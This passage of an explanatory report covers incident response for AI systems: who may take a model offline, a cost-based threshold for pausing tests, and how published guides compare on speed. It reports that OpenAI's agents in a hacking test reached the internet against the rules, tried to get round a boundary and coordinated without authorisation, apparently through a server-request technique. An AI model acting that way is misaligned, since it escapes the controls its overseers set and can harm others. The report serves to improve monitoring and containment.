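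The Coalition for Secure AI's sample plan makes one person, the incident commander, accountable for taking a model offline. Engineers carry out the decision, and lawyers are among those to consult. This is reasonable for a model with many customers, but reaching a lawyer on a weekend could use up all the time available. A better arrangement would let anyone on duty pause a test or suspend an account. The incident commander, or a named deputy, would decide whether to withdraw a widely used model. Someone with no stake in the test's schedule would approve any restart.

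Responders should not wait for proof of harm. Nelson and colleagues use a definition from US law that counts a violation of security policy as an incident. Under that definition, OpenAI had an incident by 26 May, when agents reached the internet against the rules.

O'Brien and colleagues advise responders to sort alerts into real incidents, false alarms and approved activity that looks like an attack. This is hard during a hacking test, because almost anything the agents do can pass for approved activity. Responders need a list of what each test allows, so they can treat everything else as a reason to stop. OpenAI is drafting triggers of this kind, including trying to get round a boundary and coordinating with other agents without authorisation, both of which its agents had done by 26 May.

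O'Brien and colleagues suggest automatic action for harm that is immediate and irreversible. Their examples are a model starting to describe how to design a new pathogen and the theft of a model's files.

### Setting the threshold

False alarms are costly, so the evidence needed should depend on what a stop would cost. Let p be the probability that an alert is genuine, H the harm that stopping would prevent and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when

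p × H > C

or, put differently, when p is greater than C/H.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests a month, and in one of them the agents break out and cause $5 million of harm. A monitor flags 90 per cent of breakouts and 2 per cent of harmless tests. That makes 0.9 genuine alerts and about 20 false ones a month, so the probability that any one alert is genuine is

p = 0.9 / (0.9 + 20) ≈ 4.3 per cent

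Suppose responders then check for a second sign, such as a connection to a forbidden address, that appears in half of genuine cases but only 1 per cent of false alarms. Finding it multiplies the odds by 50 and raises p to 69 per cent.

| Action | Assumed cost | p must exceed | After one alert (4.3%) | After a second sign (69%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the flagged test | $5,000 | 0.1% | Yes | Yes |
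| Stop all tests | $1 million | 20% | No | Yes |
| Withdraw a model from all customers | $20 million | 400% | No | No |

The developer should pause the flagged test at every alert, although about 95 per cent of the alerts are false. The 21 pauses cost about $105,000 a month and prevent up to $4.5 million of harm. Staff who see 20 false alarms for each real one may start to dismiss them all, which O'Brien and colleagues call alert fatigue. Software should therefore pause the test automatically, and people should decide only whether to resume. A monitor that flagged 0.2 per cent of harmless tests instead of 2 per cent would also help, because a single alert would then have a 31 per cent chance of being real, enough to justify stopping all the tests.

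No evidence could justify withdrawing the model in this example, because withdrawal costs more than the harm it prevents, so the developer would have to use a narrower measure, such as closing an account. If the expected harm were $500 million, a probability of 4 per cent would be enough to justify withdrawal. Withdrawal also costs more as more customers come to depend on a model. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days, before many customers could depend on them.

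The calculation assumes that responders can pause one test without leaving the danger active in others. If 100 tests share a message board, responders may have to pause all 100. At $5,000 each, that costs $500,000, which is worth spending only if the probability of harm is above 10 per cent. A single alert does not establish a probability that high, so it would not justify the pause unless the link between the tests also increases the possible harm. Keeping agents apart therefore makes it cheaper to stop them.

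The losses from delaying work and tightening controls are hard to estimate. OpenAI delayed training runs for its most advanced models after the incident, and SecurityBrief reports that the company accepted slower research in return for stricter controls. OpenAI has not quantified the delays or the slowdown.

### What the published guidance says about time

The three published guides help organisations plan who does what but give little guidance on how fast to act. The table adds OpenAI's own rules for comparison.

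| Guidance | Who may stop a system | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2023 | Each developer decides; several people could share the authority | Automatic action where people would be too slow |
| Nelson and colleagues, 2025 | Each organisation names the roles in its policy | Depends on scope, likely impact, urgency and available resources |
| Coalition for Secure AI, 2025 | The incident commander | Exercises every quarter; a review within one to two weeks of the incident's resolution |
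| OpenAI, 2026, for its own models | Responders who receive an urgent alert | A pause if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

Nelson and colleagues set no deadline, and a single one would make little sense because they write for organisations of every kind. They also explain that the details of incident response now change too often for a fixed manual. The Coalition for Secure AI covers a narrower subject, but its containment steps have no deadline either.

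The Coalition's framework also contains little about a developer's own model acting outside its limits. Its example of a rogue agent is one that closes a curtain when the user says "thanks". None of its six sample playbooks (prepared lists of steps for one kind of incident) covers an agent that escapes from a test, but one covers a related technique, in which an intruder makes a server send requests for them. OpenAI's agents got onto the internet in much the same way.

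The playbooks could still make a response faster, because they are written in a standard format that lets software carry them out. In one playbook, the software looks for hidden instructions in what an AI system reads. Depending on where it finds them, it suspends the user's session, filters the document or takes the agent offline, and then alerts the security team. An organisation that prepared such steps for its own agents would not need to hold a meeting before responding.

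The influence of these proposals is hard to judge. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up to *Deployment corrections*, again called for thresholds and continuous logging. Providers now close accounts, limit requests and filter answers, much as O'Brien and colleagues recommended, but some were already doing so in 2023. OpenAI announced its 30-minute rule and its plan for fixed triggers only after the Hugging Face incident.

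The Coalition for Secure AI's framework has been public since November 2025, when OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) announced it. The coalition's *CoSAI Year 2 The Future of Agentic Security* (2026) reports that the group has since published a separate framework on how to share responsibility for AI security. There seems to be no count of the organisations that follow either framework.
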